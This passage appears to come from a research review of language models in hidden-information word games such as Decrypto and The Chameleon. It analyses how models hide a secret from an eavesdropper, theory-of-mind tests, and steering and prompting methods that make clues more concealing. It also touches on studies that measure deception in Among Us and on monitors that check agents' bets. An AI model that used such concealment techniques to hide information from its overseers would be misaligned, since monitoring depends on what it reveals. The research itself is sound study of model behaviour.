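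| Eavesdropper | With human clues | With Llama 3.1-70B's clues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11% | 35% |
| GloVe | 16% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 83% |

Every eavesdropper was three to five times as successful with the model's clues as with people's. Even R1, the best eavesdropper against people, intercepted only about 28% of their later turns. Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest eavesdropper in the table, intercepted a larger share against Llama 3.1-70B. This is the best evidence that weak clues are the main reason model teams lose. The human games also lasted longer, which gave the eavesdroppers more old clues to use and should have made interception easier.

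Llama 3.1-70B's clues seem to be plain enough for almost any eavesdropper to use. Shared associations don't explain the difference, because GloVe is a poor partner for language models but still intercepted Llama on more than half of the later turns. GPT-4o's games against Llama were also slightly shorter than its games against copies of itself.

People gave away less but confused their partners more. Their partners misunderstood about 16% of turns, while miscommunication almost never ended the Llama 3.1-70B team's games. The human teams still got through about 70% of later turns without miscommunication or interception, compared with about a third for the Llama team.

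The human players won four of ten games, too few games to measure their win rate precisely. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and Lupu and colleagues don't claim that their players are representative. They write that novices won 33% of their games against "even the strongest" eavesdroppers, but their table gives 20% for both R1 and Claude and has no 33% entry. The table's figure is safer to use. The main conclusion holds either way, because people won 37% of the games replayed with GPT-4o as the eavesdropper, while the three language model teams won none of their 288 games against it.

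The replays may make the new eavesdroppers look too strong, because the speakers couldn't respond to them. Suppose that on the third turn R1 intercepts a code that Llama missed in the original game. A speaker playing against R1 would know that one more interception would lose the game and could choose safer clues, but the recorded clues stay the same. Safer clues might have confused the partner, though, so it isn't clear how many more games the people would have won.

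Some of the recorded clues also come from extra turns people played after they had lost, when they had less reason to be careful. These clues count in a replay until the new eavesdropper has made two interceptions.

No people played the eavesdropper, so the experiment can't show whether the models are better at interception than people. A human eavesdropper might have intercepted Llama's clues just as successfully.

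### Human clues with other partners

Lupu and colleagues also replayed the ten games with models in place of the human partners, this time keeping the original eavesdropper's guesses:

| Partner | Miscommunications | Share of turns misunderstood | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original games | 11 | 16% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.7 | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 34% | 7% |
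| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 40% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 19.7 | 44% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.0 | 67% | 0% |

Most models were much worse than people at understanding human clues. GPT-4o misunderstood them about twice as often as people did. The raw counts obscure some differences between models because each game ends after two miscommunications, which limits each partner to 20 mistakes in ten games.

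Claude is harder to judge. Its win rate was less than half that of the human partners, but it misunderstood only slightly more turns than they did. The gap in win rate is about two games out of ten, so it is weak evidence that Claude was a worse partner. Lupu and colleagues describe every model as significantly worse than people in this experiment, which is too strong for Claude.

The comparison also favours the original partners. After each turn, the speaker saw which clues the partner had misunderstood and could adjust the next ones. If the partner hadn't recognised a reference to basketball, for example, the speaker could avoid sports. A model in the replay gets clues adjusted to someone else's mistakes. Lupu and colleagues could check how much this matters by giving the recorded clues to people who hadn't taken part in the games. If these people did worse than the original partners, some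 of the models' apparent weakness would come from the replay.

Even so, the results reveal a weakness in GPT-4o that games between models conceal. GPT-4o had been an almost perfect partner when language models were the speakers, but their clues were too easy to expose the weakness. An evaluator who tried different partners only in those games might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had no weakness in this role.

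A new speaker might give subtler clues and halve the number of interceptions. But if its partner misunderstands a third of those clues, the team may win hardly any more games than before, and the evaluator could wrongly reject a better speaker. Changing one player at a time can miss an improvement that requires changing both. So it is worth testing each partner with both plain and subtle clues, and each new speaker with at least one partner known to understand people.

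### Why interception might improve faster than hinting

An eavesdropper has at most 24 codes to choose from and can check each one against the old clues. A speaker has about 185 billion ways to choose three clues in order, even if it uses only the 5,696 nouns available to the word-vector players. For each set it considers, the speaker has to predict what two listeners will guess, and it finds out whether it was right only after giving the clues.

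Interception may therefore benefit more from better reasoning than hinting does, but no study appears to have tested this by upgrading one role at a time across several generations of models.

Results from the two Llama models provide some support for this. When Llama 3.1-8B played all three roles, games lasted 5.2 turns on average. Upgrading only the eavesdropper to the 70B model shortened them to 3.8 turns, while upgrading only the team lengthened them to 5.9. When the 70B model played every role, games lasted 4.0 turns, so the eavesdropper gained more from the upgrade than the speaker and partner did together. But this is only one pair of models, and the 8B model sometimes failed as an eavesdropper for simple reasons, such as putting the right digits in the wrong order.

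DeepSeek-32B doesn't fit the pattern. It came out after GPT-4o and formed a stronger team, but it was a weaker eavesdropper. Lupu and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards the team as models learn to give better clues.

The 2026 results from other games don't answer the question, because they don't show how quickly the two skills are improving. GPT-5 did very well as the chameleon, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave revealing clues in Avsian and Heck's test, but the instructions in that test encouraged such clues.

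One kind of hinting failure, openly revealing the secret, does become rarer in stronger models. In *Multicultural Spyfall*, Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had six models play 9,000 games of Spyfall, in which every player except a spy knows a secret place or food. The players question each other, and the spy tries to work out the secret from their answers. Llama 3.1-8B's team openly revealed the secret in 17% of its games in English and 37% in Indonesian. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did so in any of the four languages tested.

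However, not naming the secret is a much lower standard than giving a subtle clue. By this measure, "Whopper" would not count as a leak of "Burger King". The overall ratings in Wibowo and colleagues' study also combine a model's games as the spy with its games on the other side, so they can't show which role it plays better.

Such ratings can be misleading. Mirakhor (2026) studied 21 families of models across more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which a crew tries to identify hidden impostors. Ratings based on wins tracked how well the crew detected impostors but did not track at all how well the impostors deceived the crew. Mirakhor measured deception separately by asking players for their beliefs at fixed points in the game. Similarly, a Decrypto rating that combined all three roles might rise because a model had become a better eavesdropper, even if its clues were as plain as before.

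Speakers might also fall behind because they have to use their conclusions to choose a clue, while an eavesdropper only has to report what it has concluded. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that language models are often bad at acting on what they have worked out. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity. In repeated games with two possible actions, the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time.

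If the same is true in Decrypto, a speaker could have good information about both listeners and still choose a bad clue. But picking one of two actions is very different from searching for a word. Sobotka and colleagues also tested The Chameleon, changing a model's internal activity to make it favour a different secret word. This moved the model's behaviour towards what it would have done with that word about as often as expected by chance. They think their way of representing the secret words was probably too crude, so the result doesn't settle whether speakers fail to use what they know.

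A more direct test would use several models from one family, from oldest to newest. Each would first play the eavesdropper with the same recorded clues, some from people and some from models. Each would then play the speaker in new games with the same partner and eavesdropper. If interception is improving faster than hinting, each new model should raise the interception rate as an eavesdropper by more than it lowers the rate as a speaker. Researchers would also have to check that miscommunications weren't rising, since a speaker can avoid interception by giving clues that nobody understands.

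## Asking a model what the eavesdropper will guess

When an eavesdropper intercepts a clue, the speaker may have misjudged what the eavesdropper would guess, or may have judged correctly and given the clue anyway. To find out which, researchers have paused games to ask models what they expect the eavesdropper to guess, and have looked for the answer in the models' internal activity.

### Decrypto's perspective-taking test

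Lupu and colleagues based their question on Jean Piaget's three mountains problem, in which a child must work out how a model landscape looks from another position. After the speaker gives its clues, they repeat the clues and the code in a new prompt and ask which code the eavesdropper will guess. The software then removes the question and answer from the conversation so that asking doesn't affect the rest of the game.

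The researchers count how often the speaker's prediction matches the eavesdropper's actual guess. They also count how often the speaker predicts an interception by naming the true code as the eavesdropper's guess.

The eavesdropper intercepted about 52% of turns. The smaller Llama 3.1-8B couldn't follow the question, but all the other models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when the eavesdropper has no information to guess from, and the result held when the prompt stressed that the eavesdropper does not know the keywords. These models included two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1 at high effort.

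Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure of theory of mind. The speaker answers as if the eavesdropper could see the keywords. It also fails to use its own prediction, because a speaker that predicts an interception should have given different clues.

### Why naming the true code can be the best prediction

The rate of predicted interceptions is weak evidence for either failure. The model must give a single code, so its best answer is the eavesdropper's most likely guess, even if that guess has a low probability.

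Suppose the eavesdropper has a 30% chance of guessing the true code and at most a 15% chance of guessing any other. A speaker who knows this should name the true code when asked what the eavesdropper will guess. Over ten such turns, the speaker would predict ten interceptions while expecting only three.

A speaker who could foresee every guess would predict interceptions at the true rate of 52%, but a speaker who is unsure would do better to name the true code every time, which would be correct on 52% of turns. If it named the true code on a random 52% of turns, those predictions would be correct on only about 27% of all turns. It would gain only a little on the other turns, because it would have to predict which of 23 wrong codes the eavesdropper would guess.

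The published results fit this. Llama predicted the fewest interceptions, and its predictions were the least accurate. Lupu and colleagues' claim that Llama did best on this test therefore depends on using the rate of predicted interceptions instead of accuracy, which is the plainer measure.

On the first turn, a wrong belief does not hurt the speaker's chances. If the eavesdropper guesses at random, every prediction, including the true code, has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. Real models may guess some codes more often than others. In the sample game described earlier, the eavesdropper opened with 1-2-3, and a speaker who knew of such a habit could use it to predict the guess. A speaker with no idea what the eavesdropper will guess has no reason to prefer the true code, but may repeat it because the prompt has just mentioned it.

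The claim that models ignore their own predictions has a similar problem. A speaker can name the true code as the most likely guess and still have chosen the safest clues that its partner would understand. If it treats interception as certain whatever clues it gives, then by the formula for choosing clues it gains nothing by hiding the code. The question also comes after the clues, so the speaker may not have taken the eavesdropper into account until then.

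### What the models wrote

The models' written reasoning is better evidence that something is wrong. Lupu and colleagues print four answers from the first turn of games in which the keywords are hill (1), library (2), material (3) and marriage (4), and the code is 1-4-3.

Llama had given the clues "slope", "wedding" and "fabric". It reasoned that an eavesdropper without the keywords could only make a guess "likely to be a random sequence", and predicted 2-3-4. Claude, with nearly the same clues, began by listing all four keywords among the things the eavesdropper knew. It then matched each clue to its keyword and predicted 1-4-3. The eavesdropper can't see the keywords, so Claude's reasoning was mistaken regardless of what the eavesdropper guessed. o1 made the same mistake in its answer to the standard question.

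With the reminder, o1 gave the clues "mound", "union" and "fabric", and correctly wrote that the eavesdropper didn't know the keywords. It then supposed that the eavesdropper might work out "hill", "marriage" and "material" from the clues, which is possible. But o1 wrongly assumed that the eavesdropper could turn those words into 1-4-3 using "some consistent numbering system". On the first turn, even someone who knows the keywords can't tell how they're numbered.

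Four answers are a small sample, though Lupu and colleagues describe them as representative. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Sobotka and colleagues caution that models often give plausible explanations unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. It would help to classify by hand the written reasoning from several hundred first turns and count how often it assumes the eavesdropper knows the keywords or their numbers.

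### Asking for a probability

An evaluator could learn more by asking the speaker for the chance of an interception. The Brier score, a common way to mark such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an interception as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

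This is lowest when q equals p, so the speaker does best by reporting what it believes.

The scores below for three forecasters assume that every game ends with a second interception after just under four turns, so the eavesdropper intercepts on 52% of turns. It is right 4% of the time on the first turn, so it must be right about 69% of the time on later turns to average 52%.

| What the speaker believes | Forecast of interception | Average Brier score |
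|---|---|---|
| The eavesdropper always succeeds | 100% on every turn | 0.48 |
| The eavesdropper succeeds about half the time | 52% on every turn | 0.25 |
| The eavesdropper can only guess at first | 4% on the first turn, 69% later | 0.17 |

All three speakers could name the true code on every turn and get identical results on Lupu and colleagues' test. The forecasts separate them.

Researchers already use forecasts like these elsewhere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes prompts that ask a model for the probability of a medical outcome and tell it that its answer will be scored by squared error. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a model watches a simple game and makes probability forecasts, which are scored in a similar way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes having AI agents place explicit bets on what other agents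 will do, so that a monitor can compare the bets with what happens.

A good Brier score wouldn't be enough, because the third forecaster in the table gets one using only the turn number. The evaluator should also change what the eavesdropper knows while keeping the clues the same. An eavesdropper with no record of earlier turns has about a 4% chance of intercepting. That chance should be higher for one with several old clues, and about the same as the partner's chance of success for one with the keywords. A speaker that reasons as Claude did would give nearly the same forecast for all three eavesdroppers.

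### Two tests adapted from child psychology

Lupu and colleagues also tested models in the eavesdropper's role, adapting an experiment by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington. In the original, a child sees a closed box of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and then learns that it contains pencils. The experimenter asks what the child thought was in the box before it was opened, or what another child would think was inside.

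In Decrypto, the record of old clues replaces the closed box, and the keywords replace the pencils. On every turn after the first, the researchers put three separate questions to the eavesdropper:

- A: What are the four keywords?
- B: Now that you have seen the keywords, what did you think they were before?
- C: Now that you have seen the keywords, what would a second interceptor, who hasn't seen them, think they are?

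Questions B and C use only the turns where answer A is wrong. Question B tests whether the model recognises that its own belief has changed, which psychologists call representational change. Question C tests whether it can attribute a false belief to someone else.

An answer passes the weak version of a test if it is anything other than the real keywords, and passes the strong version only if it matches answer A. Most models did well on the weak versions, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead, but no model passed either strong version more than 10% of the time.

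Lupu and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of poor self-consistency. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the models that allowed it, so randomness can't be the main cause. But the strong versions are demanding because a model has to reproduce all four words. If it had an independent 56% chance of reproducing each one, it would succeed only 10% of the time.

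Some of those words are almost impossible to reproduce by reasoning. On the second turn, the record contains three clues for four keywords, so the eavesdropper has no clue for one of them and could name almost any noun. On the third turn, there is still about a 22% chance that one keyword has no clue.

The comparison with children is also loose. A child in the Smarties experiment expected sweets and can remember expecting them. The models answer the three questions independently, so a model answering question B can't see its answer to question A. Question B is about what the model "thought", but the model can only work out what it would have said. The comparison is even looser for question C, because a second eavesdropper might reasonably guess different words.

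The weak versions are too easy for the opposite reason. Suppose the keywords are hill, library, material and marriage, and the model originally guessed mountain, school, cloth and wedding. If it now claims that it guessed hill, library, material and wedding, it has used hindsight to replace three of its guesses with the real keywords. It still passes the weak version because one word is wrong.

Partial credit would make the test more informative. For each keyword that the model originally got wrong, the evaluator could record whether the model later repeats its old guess, claims to have known the real word, or says something else. Claiming to have known the real word would be the hindsight error that the Smarties experiment tests for. The evaluator could also ask question A twice in slightly different words, to see how consistent the model is when nobody has revealed anything.

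Models can pass simpler false-belief tests without any mechanism specific to other minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined how Qwen2.5-14B handles Sally-Anne-type stories. They found a group of attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) that respond when a belief no longer matches the world. The same heads respond to an out-of-date photograph and to a copied variable in computer code. Adding a signal taken from the photograph questions to these heads shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than adding the signal taken from the belief questions did.

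### Did older models really do better?

The results are less clear than Lupu and colleagues' abstract, which says reasoning models were "significantly worse" than older models at these tasks. Llama's lead on the weak versions was slight, every model did badly on the strong versions, and Llama's predictions in the perspective-taking test were the least accurate. Its real advantage was in accounting for the fact that an eavesdropper can only guess on the first turn.

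DeepSeek-32B, a reasoning model, formed the strongest language model team at Decrypto, and Claude was the best model at understanding people's clues. But the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning models as generally worse than older ones at the game.

Lupu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' mistakes may come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for always giving a definite answer. A model trained that way might look for a solution even when the correct answer is that the eavesdropper can't know. This explanation would fit o1's invented numbering system, but nobody appears to have tested it. To do so, researchers would need to compare one model before and after the training, because Llama also differs from the reasoning models in its developer, size and training data.

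Longer reasoning can also lead a model to overestimate how much it shares with another player. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested how well models work with unfamiliar partners. With more reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to imagine a shared convention and expect their partners to follow it, and their scores with other models fell. More reasoning helped three other models, most of all Claude Opus 5.

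Llama 3.1-70B doesn't reliably track beliefs either. Sahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which its accuracy fell to 0%, and GPT-4o's to 9%, on false-belief stories selected to be difficult.

### Knowing what someone believes without using it

Most models passed the weak false-belief test, so they can recognise that an eavesdropper who hasn't seen the keywords doesn't know them. But when Claude had to predict the eavesdropper's guess, it treated the eavesdropper as knowing the keywords. Other tests have shown the same gap between recognising what someone believes and using that knowledge.

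Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked models what the characters in short stories knew and what they would do next. Llama 3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two options for each question would have scored 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake, probably by expecting characters to act on facts they didn't know.

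A reminder of what the character knew raised the score on behaviour to 63.2%, so the failure came largely from not using that information. A similar reminder didn't help o1 in Decrypto, where the speaker needs several more steps to work out what the eavesdropper will guess from what it doesn't know. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of question separately. Llama's combined score of 51.5% looks like guessing, but Llama was almost perfect on one kind of question and worse than guessing on the other.

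### From observations to beliefs to actions

Sobotka and colleagues split a player's decision into two steps, forming a belief from what the model has observed and then choosing an action that suits the belief. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two possible actions, a simplified poker game, and four-player games of The Chameleon.

The researchers measured a model's beliefs both by asking it and by reading them from its internal activity with the classifiers described earlier. The classifiers were more accurate than the model's statements for four of the five things the researchers tried to infer, including which player was the chameleon. A model's stated beliefs can therefore leave out information it has, which is another reason to be cautious about a speaker's stated prediction in Decrypto.

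The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where asking the model worked better than the researchers' cruder way of reading the word from its internal activity.

In The Chameleon, the researchers asked players who knew the secret to identify the chameleon, and asked the chameleon to name the secret. They never asked a speaker what the chameleon would infer from a clue, which is what a speaker most needs to know. The study therefore gives some evidence of how well models interpret other players' clues, but not of whether they foresee the effect of their own.

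Models in The Chameleon update their beliefs less consistently as clues accumulate. If a model estimates that the chameleon is four times as likely to give the clue "alive" as a player who knows the secret, then hearing a player give that clue should quadruple the model's odds that the player is the chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in models' beliefs with the changes that the models' own estimates implied. For beliefs read from internal activity, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value by the third turn. This correlation measures only whether a model's beliefs are consistent with its own estimates, which could also be wrong.

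Llama's failure to act on its beliefs was clearest in the two-action games. The best response to the model's estimate would have earned more about 95% of the time, as noted earlier, but that figure counts small and large gains alike, so the size of the loss is more informative. On a scale from 0 for random play to 100 for the best possible play, Llama scored about 34. Best responses to the belief read from its internal activity would have scored about 97, so almost all of the loss came after the belief had formed.

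But this belief was easy to form, because the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability, which a player can estimate by counting past moves. A simple predictor that saw only the history did nearly as well as the classifier. When the model had to identify which of two types of opponent it faced, the classifier's accuracy with the larger models was above 75% if each type had one strategy, but below 65% if each type had different strategies in red and blue rounds. The link between observation and belief was therefore weaker when the inference took several steps, as predicting an eavesdropper's guess does.

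Part of the failure to act on beliefs also came from a bias towards the action labelled A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better choice, but was much less decisive when B was better. This bias has no counterpart in a word game, where the speaker chooses between unlabelled words such as "Zeus" and "lightning".

Newer models did better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every setting, and the red and blue rounds no longer hurt them. GPT-5.4 mini, without written reasoning, nearly closed the gap between belief and action in the two-action games. The best response to its stated belief would have improved its result only 8.5% of the time in those games, but 28.1% of the time when a third action was available. A speaker in a word game chooses from thousands of words, so the gap could be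 much wider there, but nobody has measured it.

### Applying the same comparison to clues

An evaluator could give the speaker a short list of possible clues and ask, for each one, how likely the partner and the eavesdropper are to guess correctly. Applying the formula for choosing clues to these forecasts shows which clue the speaker should prefer. Running the listeners many times on each clue estimates the true chances.

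The three clues compared earlier show how this would work. The true chances of interception are 80% for the obvious clue, 30% for the middling one and 5% for the obscure one, and the middling clue is the best. Suppose the speaker always forecasts the partner's chances correctly:

| Forecasts of interception | Clue given | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30%, 5% | Obvious | The speaker had the right belief and didn't use it |
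| 5%, 3%, 1% | Obvious | The speaker acted correctly on a wrong belief |
| 5%, 3%, 1% | Middling | The belief was wrong, and the speaker didn't act on it either |

The last speaker gives the best clue, perhaps because it tends to be vague. It would get full marks on a test that scored only clues.

The evaluator should ask for the forecasts in a separate copy of the conversation, because the questions might make the speaker think about an eavesdropper it would otherwise have ignored. Supplying the list also matters because a speaker may never think of the middling clue on its own. If a model chooses well from the list but gives poor clues in ordinary play, it has trouble finding good clues, and better beliefs about the listeners wouldn't be enough to fix that.

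## Getting models to give away less

Any speaker can leak less by giving clues that nobody understands, so a method for reducing leaks works only if the teammate can still understand the clues. Researchers have tried giving models more time to think, telling them to be cryptic, altering their internal activity, teaching them to use metaphors and training them on the games.

### Reasoning, checking and rewriting

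Avsian and Heck tested three ways of using more computation on each clue in SNEAK. With step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out a few thoughts before its clue. With Self-Enhanced Test-Time Scaling, it writes several candidate clues, checks and corrects them, and picks one. With Recursive Message Refinement, which Avsian and Heck devised, it writes a clue for the secret and then a second clue based on the first. For example, if the secret is "hat", the first clue might be "magician" and the second "rabbit".

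| Speaker | Method | Utility | Leakage | Combined | Neither listener right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Standard prompt | 92 | 59 | 35 | 6 |
| | Reasoning | 83 | 48 | 39 | 13 |
| | Several candidates | 92 | 60 | 34 | 6 |
| | Second clue | 63 | 26 | 41 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | Standard prompt | 91 | 68 | 26 | 7 |
| | Reasoning | 92 | 67 | 27 | 6 |
| | Several candidates | 92 | 70 | 25 | 6 |
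| | Second clue | 77 | 47 | 34 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard prompt | 63 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| | Reasoning | 84 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| | Several candidates | 87 | 69 | 23 | 8 |
| | Second clue | 85 | 68 | 23 | 9 |

The last column estimates the percentage of clues that neither listener understands, calculated by subtracting the published leakage and combined scores from 100. This works because the evaluators are nearly always certain of their answers, so leakage is roughly the percentage of clues that give the eavesdropper the secret, and the combined score is roughly the percentage that only the partner understands.

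The second-clue method gave Gemma its best combined score, but its clues reached the partner much less often. Out of every 100 clues, about 35 fewer reached both listeners, only 6 more reached the partner alone, and 27 more reached nobody. The trade-off was better for Qwen3, with 8 more clues reaching the partner alone and 13 more reaching nobody. Reasoning raised Gemma's score by 4 points but lowered its utility by 9 points.

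The method did more than make some clues vague. If Gemma had replaced about half of its standard clues with synonyms of the category name, its utility would also have fallen to 63, but its leakage would have been about 35 and its combined score about 32. Its actual second clues leaked less and scored 41, so some of them favoured the partner.

Whether Gemma improved depends on the evaluator, though. With Llama as the evaluator, the second-clue method raised Gemma's combined score from 30 to 44, but with Mixtral it lowered the score from 39 to 33, because Mixtral as the partner missed more than half of the clues. Qwen3's score rose with all three evaluators. Avsian and Heck didn't rescore the second clues with their more natural decoys, but doing so would probably have lowered the scores of vague clues most.

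Generating several candidates made almost no difference. Checking helps only if the model checks for the right thing, and the standard instructions don't include keeping the secret from anyone.

The three methods probably changed little for GPT-5.4. Its utility appears to rise a lot with all three because the standard result they are compared with is probably faulty, as noted earlier. When its standard clues were rescored with new decoys, they had a utility of 80 and a leakage of 69. It is unclear why the second-clue method worked for the other two models but not for this one.

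Avsian and Heck also sorted clues by how they relate to the secret. Clues based on a time or occasion, such as "Thanksgiving" for "turkey", scored well and leaked relatively little. Clues based on what a thing is for also scored well but leaked more. A prompt could ask for clues based on a time or occasion, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Cryptic instructions, temperature and steering

In The Chameleon, Karabag and colleagues tried three changes to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. They changed only the team's players, not the chameleon.

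The simplest approach was to make the clues more random by raising the temperature from 0 to 1. Another was a prompt instruction to aim for about 1 on a scale from 1, "very cryptic and concealing", to 10, "highly information-revealing".

The third was steering, which changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. To find out which numbers to change, the researchers ran 700 games with the instruction at different levels and recorded the hidden states just before each clue. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the states varied most. Along the main direction, the states were ordered by instructed level.

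They needed only four games from one category for the steering. They subtracted the average hidden state at level 9 from the average at level 3, which gave a vector pointing towards concealment. They then removed the instruction, multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the hidden state at layer 40 whenever a team member chose a clue.

Each row below covers 100 games against a copy of the team's model and 100 against GPT-5:

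| Team | Catches its copy | Caught copy names the secret | Wins against its copy | Caught GPT-5 names the secret | Wins against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 44% | 86% | 6% | 82% | 5% |
| Llama, higher temperature | 33% | 88% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% | 84% | 3% |
| Llama, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, unchanged | 38% | 71% | 11% | 91% | 2% |
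| Qwen3, higher temperature | 36% | 71% | 10% | 84% | 4% |
| Qwen3, told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen3, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% | 88% | 3% |

Steering hid the secret best, but every team still won less often than the 23% it could get by ignoring the secret altogether.

When Llama was steered to hide the secret, its team caught the chameleon 21% of the time, down from 44% and no better than voting at random, so its clues no longer showed who knew the secret. If the team had still caught the chameleon 44% of the time while hiding the secret as well as it did, it would have won about 23% of its games. The cryptic instruction lowered Llama's catch rate just as much and hid the secret less well. Raising the temperature also made the chameleon harder to catch, and it didn't hide the secret at all.

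Steered Qwen3 seems to have avoided this problem, since it caught an eavesdropping copy of itself as often as before. But its clues hid the secret only from a weak eavesdropper. When GPT-5 was the eavesdropper and got caught, it still named the secret 88% of the time, and the team won 3% of its games against GPT-5.

Llama's fall from 86% to 48% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The rise in wins from 6% to 11% is only a little over one standard error, but steered teams won more often in all four comparisons, so a small real improvement is plausible.

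Some of Llama's steered clues show both good and bad ways of concealing a word. For "scarf", on a list of clothes, the team's clues were "Neck", "Wool" and "Knit" before steering and "Fabric", "Texture" and "Pattern" after it. The steered clues fit almost everything on the list. For "Burger King", the steered clues were "Sandwich", "Fries" and "Vessel", and a player who says "Vessel" looks like a chameleon who is guessing. The steered clues for "TV" were better, because "Signal", "Wave" and "Flicker" rule out most of a list of inventions but leave the chameleon unsure whether the word is "TV" or "radio".

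### What a medium level of revealing means

Karabag and colleagues also used the main direction to estimate how revealing Llama tries to be when it isn't given a level. Its hidden states fell at about level 6 out of 10. They infer that models misjudge other players' skills. On this view, a model aims for a balance between revealing and concealing, but the others can infer much more than it intended.

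That is possible, but level 6 is weak evidence for it. The scale measures how the model responds to a number in its prompt. Even at level 1, a caught copy of Llama named the secret 68% of the time, so clues at every level may be fairly revealing. A model in the middle of the scale is giving clues that are moderately plain by its own standards, which doesn't show what it expects the chameleon to guess.

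The prompt could also produce a medium level by itself. It contains two equally weighted warnings, that an obvious word may give the secret away and that a cryptic one may look suspicious. A model could choose a moderately plain word based on these warnings without representing any listener. If the main direction partly reflects the number in the instruction, removing the number might also leave the hidden state near the middle because nothing is pushing it either way.

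Steering shows that the direction affects the clues. But Llama needed a strength of 16, although 6 covers the whole range that the instructions produce. Steering that strong could make a model's words vaguer, or just stranger, for reasons unrelated to any control over how much it reveals. Adding random vectors of the same length would help rule this out, but Karabag and colleagues don't report such a test.

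A speaker could also know that its clue is too plain and still fail to find a better one. In the later study by Sobotka and colleagues, the same three researchers found that models often chose poor actions despite having good beliefs. To remedy this, they tried decoding a model's belief from its internal activity and writing it into the prompt. This changed the models' actions a great deal but didn't consistently improve their results.

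Asking speakers to forecast how likely the eavesdropper is to succeed, as suggested earlier for Decrypto, would test the claim that they misjudge how much their clues reveal. In the GPT-4.1 games, the chameleon could identify the secret from the first clue alone about 85% of the time, so forecasts far below that would show that speakers were underestimating how much they gave away.

### Simulating the listeners first

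A related experiment suggests that models are bad at predicting how others will react to a clue. In *How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a speaker proposed five clues for a three-player version of The Chameleon. A simulator built from the same language model predicted what the other two players would say after each clue and whom a judge would accuse. The speaker rated each predicted outcome from 1 to 10 and gave the clue with the best rating.

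The speaker earned a reward if the judge accused the chameleon, nothing if the judge accused the other player, and a penalty if the judge accused the speaker. The scores below are scaled so that 1 is what the same speaker earned when it could see the true reactions:

| Speaker | No simulation | Unaided simulation | Simulator trained on past games | Simulator shown similar past games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
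| Llama3-8B | 0.17 | −0.50 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.50 | −3.74 | −3.88 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Three of the four models did worse with unaided simulation than when they chose a clue without simulating. The speakers' ratings can't fully explain this, because the same speakers did better when they rated the true reactions, so their predictions must have misled them. All four models improved when the simulator was shown the five most similar moves from past games, which recorded how listeners actually behaved.

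The experiment doesn't show that the chosen clues leaked less. The chameleon never gets to guess the secret, so a revealing clue does harm only if it helps the chameleon blend in. The partner's understanding also counts only indirectly, through the judge.

### Teaching agents to use metaphors

In *CoMet*, Xu and Zhong (2025) tried to give agents a particular way of being indirect. They used the game Undercover, in which most players (the civilians) get one word, such as "bicycle", and a few (the undercover players) get a related one, such as "motorcycle". Nobody knows which group they are in. Players take turns describing their word and then vote someone out. These experiments used three civilians and two undercover players.

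A CoMet agent is an ordinary language model, usually GPT-4o here, that works through a series of prompts. It first sorts the other players' descriptions by whether they fit its own word closely, loosely or not at all. If a description seems out of place, the agent considers whether it might be a metaphor. Suppose the agent's word is "kite" and another player says "homesick bird". A kite flies, isn't alive and is tied to someone on the ground, so the agent decides that the description fits. The agent only has to judge whether an unfamiliar metaphor suits the word it already has, not work out what the metaphor means.

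The agent then estimates who shares its word and whether it is a civilian itself. It plans how much to reveal, usually starting with something vague, and writes a metaphor. The agents also practise against copies of themselves. After each game, they store their metaphors with notes on how the others interpreted them and how to improve them. They consult these records in later games, but the model itself doesn't change.

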